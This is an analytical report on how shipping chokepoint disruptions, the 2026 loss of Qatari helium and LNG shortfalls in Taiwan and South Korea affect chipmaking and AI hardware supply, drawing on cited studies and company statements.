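In 2023, El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that usually reduces rainfall in Panama, helped cause a severe drought at the Panama Canal. The canal's managers first limited ships' draft, the depth of hull below the waterline, so large ships had to carry less cargo. They later cut the number of crossings. MarineLink's *What El Niño's Return Means for Panama Canal Transits* (2026) reports waits of weeks and bids of several million dollars for a slot.

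*Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints* (Verschuur, Lumma and Hall, 2025) puts the average delay from the Panama Canal drought at 15 days and the fall in cargo through the canal at a third, over a period of 250 days. Container lines suffered less than these averages suggest because most booked crossings far ahead. Bulk carriers and gas tankers, which run to looser schedules, were more likely to wait or take another route. Electronics for the eastern United States could also land in California and continue by rail. *Panama Canal Sees El Nino Slowing Transits Next Year* (Newsroom Panama, 2026) reports that the drought led the canal to replace first come, first served with booked slots and auctions, which favours valuable cargo in any future shortage.

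Another shortage may be coming. El Niño returned in 2026, and in August the canal announced that it would cap crossings at 34 a day from 4 September and 32 from 15 September, compared with a capacity of about 40, according to MarineLink's *Panama Canal to Cap Daily Transits* (2026). The canal raised the number of daily slots back to 34 in November, but that month's rainfall was the lowest on record. Schuler (2026) reports in *Panama Canal Cuts Draft Limit After Record-Low November Rainfall* that the canal will lower the draft limit for its larger locks from 50 feet to 49 on 27 December. It has announced no new cut in crossings, so conditions remain much better than in 2023, but the dry season is still to come.

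### The Red Sea since 2023

Most container lines left the Red Sea in December 2023, after the Houthis began attacking merchant ships. MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026) gives figures from the shipping association BIMCO for the combined capacity of container ships using the Suez Canal, measured in TEU (one TEU is one 20-foot container). Weekly capacity averaged 1.29 million TEU in 2023 before the lines left, fell to 330,000 in the last week of the year, and averaged 141,000 from February 2024 to mid-2026, or 11% of the level in the same weeks of 2023.

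Several factories in Europe soon ran out of parts. In January 2024, Suzuki stopped its Hungarian plant for a week because engines from Japan were late, and Volvo Cars stopped its plant in Ghent for three days while it waited for gearboxes. Tesla halted most production near Berlin from 29 January to 11 February and blamed longer shipping times. If the detour added 10 to 14 days, Volvo's three-day stop implies that it had 7 to 11 days of stock. If shipping was the whole explanation for Tesla's stop, it must have had almost no spare stock of at least one part. All three plants restarted while ships were still going round Africa, which fits the idea that the detour caused a single gap in deliveries.

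Freight rates took longer to recover because the detour kept ships busy. Drewry's index rose from about $1,400 at the end of November 2023 to nearly $4,000 in late January and $5,900 in July. BIMCO estimates that the detour raised world demand for container ships by about 10%. According to TR Monitor's *Carriers begin returning to the Red Sea route*, a return to Suez would free only roughly 6% of the fleet. If BIMCO is right and there had been no spare ships, the detour would have cut the amount of cargo the world's container ships could carry by about 9%.

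New ships filled much of the gap. Owners had ordered many during the pandemic boom, and the container fleet grew by roughly a tenth in 2024. By early 2026, long-term rates from the Far East to Europe were at their lowest since before the attacks, according to Xeneta data in Global Maritime Hub's *Red Sea container shipping return puts 2026 contract rates under pressure*. Nearly all the traffic was still going round Africa. Hopes of a return to Suez helped to lower those rates, but shipowners probably would not have accepted them if ships had been scarce.

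Ships' return to the Red Sea has been uneven. *The Gradual Return of Ships to the Red Sea* (Murray and Longley, 2026) reported that Maersk moved a regular service back to Suez in January 2026. The Iran war began the next month, and The Maritime Executive's *Maersk and Hapag to Shift One Route to Suez-Red Sea Transit* describes the carriers' move in July as another attempt to return. Using Suez saves one Maersk service between the Middle East and the US East Coast an average of seven days westbound and up to 14 eastbound, according to MarineLink's *Maersk Resumes Suez Canal Route From Middle East to US* (2026).

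In the first two weeks of October, container capacity through Suez averaged 753,000 TEU a week, just over half its level in the same weeks of 2023. According to BIMCO, the canal handled 36% of all container capacity using either Suez or the Cape, compared with 80% before the attacks. Ship & Bunker's *Container Lines Shift 63% of Far East-Europe Capacity Back to Suez Canal* gives a higher share, from the data company Alphaliner, because it covers only Far East–Europe trade and counts the capacity assigned to each service. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd are moving three more Asia–Europe services back to Suez between 4 December and 14 January (Schuler, 2026, *Maersk, Hapag-Lloyd Expand Suez Canal Return With Three More Gemini Services*).

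In 2023 and 2024, tankers kept sailing through the Red Sea after container lines had left. By September 2026 the pattern had reversed, with Houthi threats driving Saudi oil away from Bab el-Mandeb while container ships were coming back. They were returning despite Houthi advances near the strait, which gCaptain's *Container Shipping Returns to Suez Despite Rising Red Sea Risks* (2026) describes. How safe a passage is can depend on a ship's flag, owner and cargo, so a count of container ships may be a poor guide to the flow of fuel.

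Ending a detour can also congest ports. Ships that left ten days earlier and sailed around the Cape arrive at the same time as ships that took the canal, so terminals may have to handle twice the usual cargo for about ten days. BIMCO's analyst notes that the return to Suez has coincided with more congestion in Asian ports.

### Estimates across chokepoints

In a *Nature Communications* study, Verschuur and colleagues estimated the value of trade put at risk by chokepoint disruptions in an average year. The study covers 24 passages and eight hazards: cyclones, drought, earthquakes, piracy, accidental blockages, terrorism, armed conflict within a country and conflict between states. For each combination of passage and hazard, they multiply the annual probability of an event by its length in days, the share of traffic it stops and the value of trade that normally passes in a day, then add up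 the results.

The estimate for drought at the Panama Canal assumes that a drought like the one in 2023 happens once in 40 years, lasts 250 days and stops a third of the trade. On average, this stops about two days' worth of canal trade a year (250 ÷ 3 ÷ 40), or $4.3 billion.

The total for all passages is $192 billion a year, about 0.8% of world trade. Most of this trade still arrives, but late or by another route, so the economic loss is much smaller, at $10.7 billion. In the model, ships divert if the closure lasts longer than the detour would take at 16 knots, and otherwise wait. The loss includes the costs of delay, extra sailing and insurance, lost canal tolls, and lost production when a delay lasts longer than a company's stocks.

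| Passage | Trade disrupted in an average year | Economic loss | Loss per $100 disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bab el-Mandeb | $58.3 billion | $4.2 billion | $7 |
| Suez Canal | $44.2 billion | $2.0 billion | $5 |
| Taiwan Strait | $37.3 billion | $0.9 billion | $2 |
| Strait of Malacca | $12.8 billion | $2.0 billion | $16 |
| Strait of Hormuz | $1.9 billion | $0.4 billion | $21 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how much a detour reduces losses. Each dollar of disrupted trade leads to about nine times as much loss at Hormuz, where ships have no detour, as in the Taiwan Strait, where the detour is short. Malacca is an exception because most of its loss is the cost of extra piracy insurance, which applies even to ships that get through.

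The low figure for the Taiwan Strait mostly reflects ships avoiding typhoons or a conflict on their way past the island, and is based on the assumption that short detours are available. It is of little use for estimating what would happen if Taiwan's own ports and airports closed.

The study leaves out ways to reduce losses, such as switching to aircraft or trucks and buying from another supplier. It also leaves out the losses that spread when one factory's stoppage deprives its customers of parts. It therefore describes its estimates as an upper bound in one place and a lower bound in another. It puts the added cost of higher container rates at $3.4 billion a year in the results but $7.6 billion in the discussion. The country figures also need some caution because the study's data release, *Maritime chokepoint dependencies and systemic risks* (2025), corrects an error in the original estimates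 of how much each country's trade depends on each chokepoint.

The $1.9 billion for Hormuz is also an annual average, so we cannot use it to estimate the cost of the 2026 crisis. A rare event adds little to an annual average even if it is disastrous when it happens, and the data on conflicts between states end in 2014.

Devetak, Verschuur and Klimek (2026), in *Adaptive rerouting reshapes impacts of maritime chokepoint disruptions*, simulated 35,954 individual ships choosing routes between 1,651 ports. When they tested the model on the *Ever Given* blockage, its predicted changes in arrivals at each port had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual changes, a fair match but far from exact. After ships have rerouted, each extra day of a Suez closure reduces arrivals at the world's ports by about 3% of a normal day's total. The loss is 2.2% for Panama, 2.1% for Malacca and 7.7% for all three together.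 One would expect lasting losses like these when a fixed number of ships make longer voyages.

Uncertainty about when a closure will end adds to the losses. In a simulated 50-day closure of all three passages, the world lost 4.6 days' worth of arrivals when operators didn't know the end date and 3.8 when they knew it from the start, because they could then choose better between waiting and diverting. Operators in the Red Sea and the Gulf have not known when the disruptions there would end.

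Veetil and Vemmarath (2026), in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, model how missing inputs reduce production across 87 economies and 50 industries. They assume that a closed passage loses 90% of its sea trade. Closing Hormuz would remove production worth 2.8% of world GDP, or at least half of that if Gulf pipelines carry some of the oil. South Korea, which sells little through the strait, would lose about 10% of its GDP before accounting for the pipelines. Closing Malacca, the Korea Strait and the waters around Taiwan together would reduce world GDP by only 0.4%, because ships can mostly take other routes.

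These are estimates of what a long closure could do if no reserves were used and higher prices did nothing to ease shortages. The paper says they are not forecasts. Its model doesn't cut Taiwan's chip exports, because those go by air. It also can't isolate helium or HBM within its 50 broad industries, so a shortage of a minor input would hardly show up in the results, even if it stopped a large fab.

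Känzig and Raghavan (2025), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Supply Chain Shocks*, studied real disruptions at places such as Suez and Panama. They found that shipping costs and prices rose persistently and economic activity fell. Their results support the view that disruptions affect the whole economy even when ships can take another route, but the study doesn't measure the effects on electronics separately.

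### What carries over to AI hardware

Detours are mostly a manageable cost for AI equipment shipped in containers. Suppose a container holds $500,000 of cooling equipment and server parts. Higher rates during the Red Sea crisis would have added about $4,500, or 0.9% of the goods' value. Ten extra days at sea would add about $1,400 in interest at 10% a year. Verschuur and colleagues put the cost of delay much higher, at 1% of the goods' value per day, or $50,000 for the ten days. The actual cost depends on whether the delay holds up anything else.

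If thirty kinds of parts for a data centre sail at the same time, a ten-day detour delays the site by ten days at most. The delays can add up if materials, components and finished equipment cross the same passage one after another. Three crossings could make the first finished unit 30 days late, unless companies along the way have stock. Once the new voyage time is known, companies can avoid most of these delays by ordering earlier.

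The fab fires are a better guide than the container cases to losing a source of fuel or gas, as in the Hormuz crisis, because the fires removed output that rerouting ships couldn't replace. After the Renesas fire, one plant lost about three months of full production, and customers couldn't quickly move their orders because other fabs were busy. Buyers of AI chips would face the same difficulty if a missing input stopped a leading fab, since few others can make those chips.

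Buyers could also rush to order again, as they did during the pandemic. When delivery times lengthen, buyers order extra to protect themselves, and suppliers can't easily tell these orders from real demand. A shipping crisis that cut supply only slightly could therefore cause a larger shortage for companies that were slow to order or couldn't pay in advance.

The earlier disruptions mostly hit one passage at a time, which left ships free to use the others. That is less true in 2026. Asian buyers who replace Qatari LNG with American gas need either the Panama Canal or a much longer voyage. Schuler reports that disruption in the Middle East has increased demand for the canal, particularly from energy carriers. Another deep cut in canal crossings would force more of those tankers onto the long route, so the same number of tankers would deliver less gas.

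## What has the loss of Qatari helium done to chipmaking?

The loss of Qatari helium has roughly tripled spot prices and led suppliers to ration some customers, but no chip plant is confirmed to have lost output because of it. Many people expected much worse in March, because Qatar had supplied about a third of the world's helium and chip plants have no good substitute for it.

### What helium does in a fab

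Helium's most important use in chipmaking is in etching. An etching machine removes material from a wafer with plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, inside a vacuum chamber. The plasma heats the wafer, and the heat would escape slowly on its own because the wafer touches its support at only a few points, with near-vacuum in between. The machine therefore blows helium into the gap to carry heat from the wafer to the cooled support.

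A wafer can go through hundreds of etching steps. In Scientific American's *The AI boom is dangerously dependent on helium*, Mike Corbett of Linx Consulting says that a wafer etched at 150°C comes out with a different shape from one etched at 100°C, so the temperature has to stay the same from wafer to wafer. Fabs also use helium in vacuum chambers, according to DW, and to flush out toxic residue after washing wafers, according to Entrepreneur.

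Helium conducts heat about six times as well as nitrogen and over eight times as well as argon, and it doesn't react with anything on the wafer. Hydrogen conducts heat slightly better, but it burns. Neon is inert but conducts heat only about a third as well as helium. The physicist Moses Chan estimated in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) that neon might also cost 10,000 times as much. Neon would be a poor substitute even if that estimate is far too high.

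Corbett says helium lets a fab process more wafers an hour, which suggests that some steps could still run with another gas, but more slowly. The fab would have to adjust and test each step it switched, and it could lose a lot of output in the meantime.

### How the closure stopped the helium

Natural gas from Qatar's offshore field contains a trace of helium. The LNG plants at Ras Laffan chill the gas to about −162°C, which liquefies the methane but not the helium, so the helium collects in the leftover gas. Two of Qatar's three helium plants extract it from this waste gas, according to Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant interviewed by Scientific American. The helium is then liquefied by chilling it to about −269°C.

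These helium plants can run only while the LNG plants do. If tankers cannot leave the Gulf, the LNG storage tanks fill up and the LNG plants have to stop, which cuts off the waste gas that the helium plants use. In March, Iran's attacks probably stopped production before the tanks were full. Qatar halted production on 2 March, only two days after the closure began, and declared force majeure on 4 March, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026).

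More strikes followed. According to the same report, the damage cut Qatar's helium exports by 14% and would take years to repair. That figure covers only the lasting loss and excludes the initial halt in all production. It equals less than 5% of world supply, so most of the helium missing in 2026 was lost to idle plants and blocked ships rather than destroyed equipment.

Helium is shipped as a liquid in insulated containers that each hold 11,000 gallons, or about 42,000 litres. Each load becomes roughly 30,000 cubic metres of gas when it warms up. The United States produced 81 million cubic metres in 2025, according to Fortune. The United States and Canada account for 46% of world production and Qatar for 33% (Hutcheson, 2026, *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update*). These figures imply that world production was around 180 million cubic metres and that Qatar made about 60 million of it,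 enough to fill some 2,000 containers a year, or five or six a day.

Scientific American puts the world's fleet at roughly 2,000 containers. If they carry all of the world's helium, each makes only about three trips a year, so a container that gets stuck, or ends up empty in the wrong port, can be out of use for months. Entrepreneur mentions about 200 containers, which may be the number stranded by the war. If so, the world lost a third of its helium supply but only a tenth of its containers, so the remaining containers would be enough once suppliers had moved them from Qatar's routes to American ones. This is why Kornbluth expected the shortage to feel worse early on than later, and why he thought the disruption would last at least two months after the strait reopened.

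Liquid helium slowly boils away because even good insulation lets in some heat. NPR (2026) reported in March that users have to take delivery of it soon after production. Helium keeps better as a gas. Lita Shon-Roy of TECHCET, which advises on chip materials, told Scientific American that 0.1% to 1% of the gas leaks out each month. At that rate, a fab with a six-month stock would lose at most about 6% of it in that time, but helium gas takes up a lot of room.

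Gas suppliers can store helium in salt caverns. *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*, by Petroni and Orru, lists only three large sites: Beaumont in Texas, one in Germany and one in Russia. Linde, the largest industrial gas company, opened a cavern at Beaumont last year that can hold over 3 billion cubic feet, or about 85 million cubic metres. If chipmakers use a quarter of the world's helium, a full cavern would supply all of them for nearly two years. But the cavern may not be full, and its helium can reach a fab in Taiwan only if a plant is available to liquefy it and a container is free to carry it.

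### How much did Taiwan and South Korea buy from Qatar?

Published figures for Taiwan's and South Korea's dependence on Qatar range from about 55% to 88%, two of which are clearly defined. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. South Korea got 64.7% of its imported helium from Qatar in 2025, according to Korea International Trade Association data cited in Slashdot's *Qatar Helium Shutdown Puts Chip Supply Chain On a Two-Week Clock*.

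Some sources give lower shares, about 69% for Taiwan and 55% for South Korea, but they cover other years or count imports from the whole Gulf. Counting more sellers can only raise the share, so the difference must come from the year, the product category or whether imports are measured by weight or value. The year alone could explain most of the difference for Taiwan. If Taiwan's share rose evenly from 46% to 88%, it was 67% two years before the end of that period.

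The rare-gas category also includes gases that Qatar hardly exports, so Taiwan's dependence for helium alone may have been higher than 88%. All four figures indicate that both countries were at high risk from a closure of Hormuz. The harm depended on their stocks and on how quickly they found helium elsewhere.

### A shortage of about 15%

The world had a helium surplus before the war, which would offset part of the loss from Qatar. Kornbluth estimated that losing 30% of global capacity, less a surplus of 15%, would leave a net shortage of about 15%.

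If Qatar instead supplied 30% of the full 115 units, the loss is 34.5 units and the shortage is almost 20, so Kornbluth's figure is rough. It also depends on producers elsewhere being able to deliver all of the surplus, which takes containers and time.

A 15% shortage can affect some users more than others. According to Petroni and Orru, about a quarter of all helium goes to chip companies. If their share is 24%, they need 24 of every 100 units normally supplied, and the shortage leaves 85. If chipmakers get all 24, other users have 61 units instead of the 76 they want, a cut of about a fifth. With the larger shortage, the others would lose about a quarter. Hospitals also tend to get priority, so balloon sellers, welders and some laboratories would lose more.

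Chipmakers can easily afford to outbid these users. Corbett says helium makes up less than 1% of the cost of a processed wafer. If helium accounted for 1% of the $5,000 manufacturing cost in Epoch AI's GPU example, it would cost $50. Tripling its price would then add $100, or 0.25% of the GPU's $40,000 price.

According to Hutcheson, GlobalFoundries, which makes less advanced chips, expected in May that helium would lower its profit margin by about half a percentage point in each remaining quarter of 2026. That is about half a cent per dollar of sales, too little to justify shutting a fab.

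### Why the highest bidder can still go short

Most helium is sold under long-term contracts, so a chipmaker can bid only for gas that isn't already committed to other users. A Wall Street Journal report published by To Vima in late March described buyers competing for scarce short-term cargoes after their usual suppliers cut deliveries. Because this short-term market is so small, a moderate world shortage can raise the price a lot without increasing supply much.

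A supplier that declares force majeure generally gives each customer a share of its contracted amount. Suppliers can favour critical users, and Kornbluth expected chipmakers to do well, but suppliers don't have to give every fab its full contracted amount. Cliff Cain of Pulsar Helium told CBS News that American chip and electronics companies were among those that had received force majeure and allocation letters by March. Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026) reported that some helium customers should expect half their normal supply.

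Replacement helium must also be pure enough for chipmaking. Fabs test each new source before using it, because tiny amounts of contamination can ruin wafers. This testing takes months, according to Scientific American. Large gas companies can shorten the wait if they already supply a fab from several countries and purify all the helium to the same standard. A small fab with one approved supplier would have to wait longer, even if it were willing to pay more.

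Tom's Hardware cautioned that giving chipmakers priority cannot solve a physical shortage of helium. Delivery delays matter too, since a fab in South Korea with first claim on helium in Texas could still run out if the container arrives three weeks late.

### From the March warnings to November

Early forecasts varied. Tom's Hardware put the chip supply chain on a "two-week clock", while Kornbluth said users faced no physical shortage yet because helium that had left Qatar before the war was still in transit. Cain, whose company explores for helium and so gains when buyers worry about supply, told CBS News that everything from car chips to iPhones would "definitely be affected". SK Hynix and TSMC, which had an interest in calming customers, played down the danger.

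In April, Moody's warned about the roughly $650 billion that large cloud companies planned to invest in AI. *The AI economy runs on helium* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called this a $650 billion problem, but the figure is the planned investment, not an estimate of the loss. A brief helium shortage would delay some of the chips, and the companies could still spend the money later.

Helium spot prices kept rising even though the feared shutdowns didn't come. NPR reported increases of up to 50% by mid-March, and To Vima reported that prices had more than doubled by late March. On 18 October, CBS News' *60 Minutes* reported that they had tripled.

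Contract prices seem to have risen much less. Air Products, a large helium supplier, said in the spring that the market had gone from surplus to shortage, but it expected its helium prices not to bottom out until around the end of the year, according to MarketBeat. On its July earnings call, Air Products (2026) apparently described helium as a 2% drag on results in the quarter to June, though the transcript garbles the word. The drag may partly reflect lower volumes, but it would be hard to explain if most customers were paying twice as much as a year earlier. Old contracts, some signed during the surplus, protected many buyers from the spot price.

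The table gives the chipmakers' main protections and what they reported.

| Company | Protection | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Several suppliers, large stocks, recycling | No significant impact expected (June) |
| SK Hynix | Several suppliers, stocks of perhaps four to six months | "Almost no chance" of being affected (March) |
| Samsung | Similar stocks, recycling, American helium | No measurable effect (May) |
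| Intel and Micron | Mostly American helium | No measurable effect (May) |
| GlobalFoundries | Extra supplies arranged early in the year | About half a point of profit margin each quarter (May) |
| Infineon | Helium from several regions | Production unaffected (June) |
| Polar Semiconductor | Three suppliers | One supplier rationing (autumn) |
| Chinese fabs | Domestic helium, export ban, imports | No confirmed loss |

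Hutcheson, a chip industry analyst at TechInsights, called the shortage "still a nothing burger" in May, ten weeks after it began. It was rather early to judge by sales. A wafer spends about three months in the fab, so a drop in wafers started in April would not reduce sales until July. Companies' statements about production were better evidence, because companies know immediately if their machines are idle.

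The autumn evidence comes mostly from smaller buyers. Polar Semiconductor, an American company that makes power and sensor chips, not accelerators, told *60 Minutes* that it would have to shut its factory outside Minneapolis if it ran out of helium, according to *CBS News' 60 Minutes Recaps Election Interference, Helium Shortage* (2026). Marketplace reported in November that one of Polar's three suppliers had restricted its deliveries. Polar's helium was therefore being rationed, but the company had not shut down.

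Euronews' *US designates helium as critical amid European supply squeeze* (2026) reported that European buyers were also under pressure in October. On 6 November, Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she hadn't heard of any companies shutting plants. As an outsider, she might miss a short stoppage, but a long one at TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix would be hard to hide because their customers were waiting for every accelerator and HBM stack they could get.

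### Did stocks only postpone the damage?

The best argument that the danger will last starts with chipmakers' helium stocks. Firstpost (2026) reported on 31 March that Samsung and SK Hynix had enough helium for four to six months. Without new deliveries, they would have run out between the end of July and the end of September.

But other suppliers kept delivering, so the stocks had to cover only the missing share, as with Taiwan's LNG. If that share was 65% for each company, as it was for South Korea's imports, the stocks would have lasted 6 to 9 months (4 ÷ 0.65 to 6 ÷ 0.65), until between early October and early January. On this calculation, companies could still have been using stocks to cover a shortage in November, even though none had shut down by then.

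But South Korea turned to other suppliers before its stocks ran out. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) cites customs data showing that the United States had become the three countries' leading source of helium and other noble gases by July. If American helium replaced half of the Qatari supply, South Korea's stocks would last about twice as long. If it replaced all of it, they wouldn't have to fall at all. The customs data combine several gases, so they don't show how much of the lost Qatari helium was replaced.

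Cavern storage also makes a sudden collapse less likely. A 15% shortage from March to October would total about 18 million cubic metres worldwide, roughly a fifth of what Linde's new cavern can hold. Air Products said that helium from its cavern at Beaumont let it serve customers despite the cuts in Qatari supply, according to Petroni and Orru. They also quote Andrei Quinn-Barabanov of Moody's, who said existing caverns held more than the industry's annual consumption. The claim is plausible if he meant the chip industry, since Linde's cavern alone can hold nearly twice what chipmakers use in a year. If he meant all users of helium, the caverns would need to hold around 180 million cubic metres.

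Petroni and Orru published their account on 25 June, when Qatar was preparing to resume LNG shipments. The truce collapsed two weeks later. On 10 July China temporarily banned helium exports. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *China's temporary helium export ban* that the move suggested Beijing expected a long disruption. In *Helium shock threatens advanced chipmaking as Asia shifts dependence to the US*, published three weeks after the ban, Yu (2026) still treated the shortage as a threat to advanced chips.

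Spot prices had tripled in October and some suppliers were still rationing, which is hard to explain with Kornbluth's arithmetic. If Qatar's helium production had recovered to about half its prewar rate by November, as its LNG exports had, the world would have lost 15 units of supply. That is just enough to use up the old surplus, so there should have been almost no shortage.

Several things could explain this. Less helium may have left the Gulf than Qatar produced. Demand from chipmakers may have grown. Suppliers may have held helium back to refill their caverns, or the surplus may have been smaller than Kornbluth thought. Any of these would mean users had less protection than his estimate implied.

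Predictions of shutdowns within weeks were wrong. After nine months, it also looks less likely than it did in the summer that stocks merely delayed the harm, mainly because Asian buyers found other sources of helium before their stocks ran out. Fabs with few suppliers are still at risk, and all fabs would be if a second large source failed before Qatar recovered. The surplus Kornbluth describes could cover the loss of half of Qatar's output, but not the loss of a large American plant as well.

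### Recycling, new sources and repairs

Recycling can greatly reduce the amount of helium a fab has to buy. Hutcheson reports that TSMC recovers 80% to 90% of the helium it uses, so it would need only 10 to 20 new units for every 100 it uses. If Qatar had supplied 88% of the new helium, TSMC would lose 9 to 18 units, compared with 88 for a fab that recycles none. TSMC could cover that gap from stocks for much longer than the other fab could.

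Corbett, by contrast, told Scientific American that chipmakers don't use closed-loop recycling, because helium was too cheap to justify the pipes and machinery. He may have been describing the usual practice, to which TSMC is an exception, or the 80% to 90% figure may apply only to certain tools or sites. Samsung has its own recovery system and is speeding up its adoption, according to Hutcheson. Several Chinese companies are developing systems that could recover up to 98%, Tom's Hardware reports. Fabs can add such equipment gradually, but it does little to help a plant that is about to run out of helium.

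New sources will also take time. Air Liquide, a French gas supplier, opened a plant near Taichung on 27 March to give Taiwanese chipmakers a wider choice of helium. The plant doesn't extract helium, so it mainly helps fabs switch between sources. Petroni and Orru also mention new supply agreements between Air Liquide and SK Hynix and between Air Products and Samsung. These cover industrial gases in general and don't show how much extra helium either chipmaker will get.

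China can make about 1.2 million cubic metres of ultra-high-purity helium a year, according to figures from Tom's Hardware. This is under 3% of what chipmakers worldwide use, if they use a quarter of the world's 180 million cubic metres. Li's *China reshapes helium supply chain as semiconductor demand rises, import risks persist* (2026) reports that China still imported much of its helium in August. Russia is another major producer. American and European sanctions keep its helium from many buyers but don't stop Chinese fabs from using it.

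The United States has an estimated 8.5 billion cubic metres of recoverable helium, enough to last about a century at the 2025 rate. But wells, processing plants and liquefiers limit how much it can supply. Blue Spruce Operating plans a helium and natural gas plant in Wyoming, Marketplace reports. The US government designated helium a critical material on 23 October, which makes more federal financing available to producers, according to CBS News' *U.S. designates helium a critical material*. The government sold the last of its own helium reserve in 2024.

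Heavier use of American helium replaces dependence on Hormuz with dependence on the United States. Wang (2026) warned about this in July in *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk*. A storm, a fire or an export restriction there could now affect Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together. The shipping risk is smaller, because containers can cross the United States by rail and sail from the Pacific coast, avoiding the Panama Canal.

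For helium buyers, the reopening of Hormuz matters more than the end of repairs to Qatar's damaged plants, which QatarEnergy's chief executive expected to take three to five years, Axios reported in April. If only the 14% loss from the damaged plants remained, Qatar could supply 86% of its former exports once gas processing and shipping returned to normal, even before the repairs were finished. The world would then be short of about 5% of its old supply, well within the prewar surplus that Kornbluth described.

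## Can Taiwan and South Korea keep their chip plants powered?

Taiwan and South Korea lost most of their Qatari gas in spring 2026, but no fab in either country is confirmed to have stopped for lack of fuel. State energy companies bought other cargoes at high prices, and Taiwan's government kept the extra cost off electricity bills. Taiwan was more vulnerable because it gets a larger share of its electricity from gas, bought a larger share of that gas from Qatar, and can store less.

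### Dependence on Qatari gas

Taiwan imports around 96% of its energy, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Estimates It Has Enough Gas Supply Through September* (2026). South Korea also imports almost all its fuel, but nearly a third of its electricity comes from nuclear reactors, which run for over a year on one load of fuel. Taiwan shut its last reactor in May 2025.

The Taiwanese shares in the table come from Simorre's *Crisis in the Strait of Hormuz* (2026), a memo for the French institute Ifri. The South Korean import shares are customs data from Kumagai and Lee (2026) of S&P Global, and South Korea's gas share is Epoch AI's estimate.

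| | Taiwan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Gas share of electricity | 48% | 30–40% |
| Qatar's share of LNG imports, 2025 | 34% | 15% |
| Electricity from Qatari gas | 16% | About 5% |
| Australia's share of LNG imports | 34% | 31% |
| US share of LNG imports | 10% | 9% |
| Legal minimum LNG stock | 11 days, rising to 14 in 2027 | 9 days |

The third row is the product of the first two. It is only approximate for South Korea, because it assumes power plants burn the same mix of gas as other gas users. South Korea also bought 4% of its LNG from Oman, but Oman's export terminal is outside the Strait of Hormuz.

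### What Taiwan's 11 days measure

Many reports treat the 11-day figure as a measurement of actual stock. *Can the energy system absorb a prolonged interruption?* (2026), from the little-known analysis site Vigil Consilium, identifies it as the legal minimum. AmCham Taiwan's *Energy Security Returns to the Forefront* (2026) describes it as storage capacity.

Taiwan's gas stock seems close to the legal minimum. Economic affairs minister Kung Ming-hsin said on 5 March that Taiwan had more than 11 days of gas, above the legal requirement (Taipei Times, 2026). CSIS's *The Iran Conflict Illuminates Taiwan’s Unique Energy Security Challenge* puts the reserve at 12 days, and Domino Theory puts it at eight to 11. Taiwan receives about 30 LNG shipments a month, so every day without a ship uses up roughly a day of stock.

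South Korea keeps the size of its LNG stock secret, but an official told Kumagai and Lee that it was "well above" nine days' supply. Solutions for Our Climate, a campaign group, calculates that full tanks at the state gas company, Kogas, would hold 55 days of its average supply or 38 days of its winter supply. Half-full tanks would last 19 days in winter.

Both countries' stocks last longer if only Qatar stops delivering. Taiwan's 11-day stock would last about a month, as explained earlier. Even if South Korea held only the required nine-day stock, it would last about two months (9 ÷ 0.15 = 60 days).

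### Why higher power prices wouldn't stop TSMC

TSMC used about 25,000 GWh of electricity in 2024, around 8% of Taiwan's consumption. In April, Epoch AI calculated that this cost NT$95 billion, or about $3 billion, at the average industrial price of NT$3.81 per kilowatt-hour. That is slightly over 3% of TSMC's revenue, which was about $90 billion. Epoch AI puts the share at under 3%, but the difference hardly matters.

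The table shows what higher prices would do if TSMC's revenue and other costs stayed the same. It uses a 50% operating margin, in line with Epoch AI's figure.

| Power price | TSMC's annual bill | Share of revenue | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 level | $3 billion | 3% | 50% |
| Doubled | $6 billion | 7% | 47% |
| Ten times higher | $30 billion | 33% | 20% |

The price of electricity would have to rise sixteenfold to wipe out TSMC's profit, and TSMC could pass the added cost on to its customers. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays its suppliers, mainly TSMC, $10,000 for a GPU that it sells for $40,000. Electricity would account for about $330 of the $10,000, so a tenfold rise in its price would add about $3,000, or 7.5% of what Nvidia's customer pays.

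A tenfold rise is also far beyond most forecasts. Epoch AI cites an estimate from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies that a year-long closure of Hormuz could raise European gas prices to almost four times their prewar level. If Taiwan paid four times as much for gas and the same for its other power sources, its average electricity cost would rise to at most two and a half times the old level (0.5 × 4 + 0.5). Coal would probably get more expensive too, but not enough to threaten TSMC's profits.

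The same argument is weaker for fabs that make cheap chips, which have lower margins.

### When there is too little power to buy

High margins let TSMC outbid other customers, but they don't help if power plants have no fuel. Supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, so if power plants generate too little, the grid's frequency falls and the operator has to disconnect customers before more plants trip. In March, Goldman Sachs analysts listed "physical gas availability" and delivery timing among Taiwan's main risks, according to the Taipei Times.

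Even a brief gas interruption can cause a blackout. In August 2017, a mistake during maintenance cut off gas to Taiwan's Tatan power plant for about two minutes. The plant's six units shut down, and millions of homes lost power in the cuts that followed.

Epoch AI suspects that Taiwan and South Korea would ration power to other businesses before chip plants. This is a guess about the governments' priorities rather than a description of legal rules about who loses power first, but past shortages in both countries support it. During rolling blackouts in May 2021, Taiwan's state utility, Taipower, mostly spared the science parks that house TSMC's fabs. In September 2011, South Korea's grid operator began its rolling cuts with homes, shops and small factories.

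Austin's city utility did the opposite during the Texas winter storm of February 2021, telling its largest industrial customers, including chip plants, to shut down so that it could supply homes and hospitals. All three shortages lasted hours or days. In a fuel shortage lasting weeks, a government might find it harder to keep chip plants running while homes had no power.

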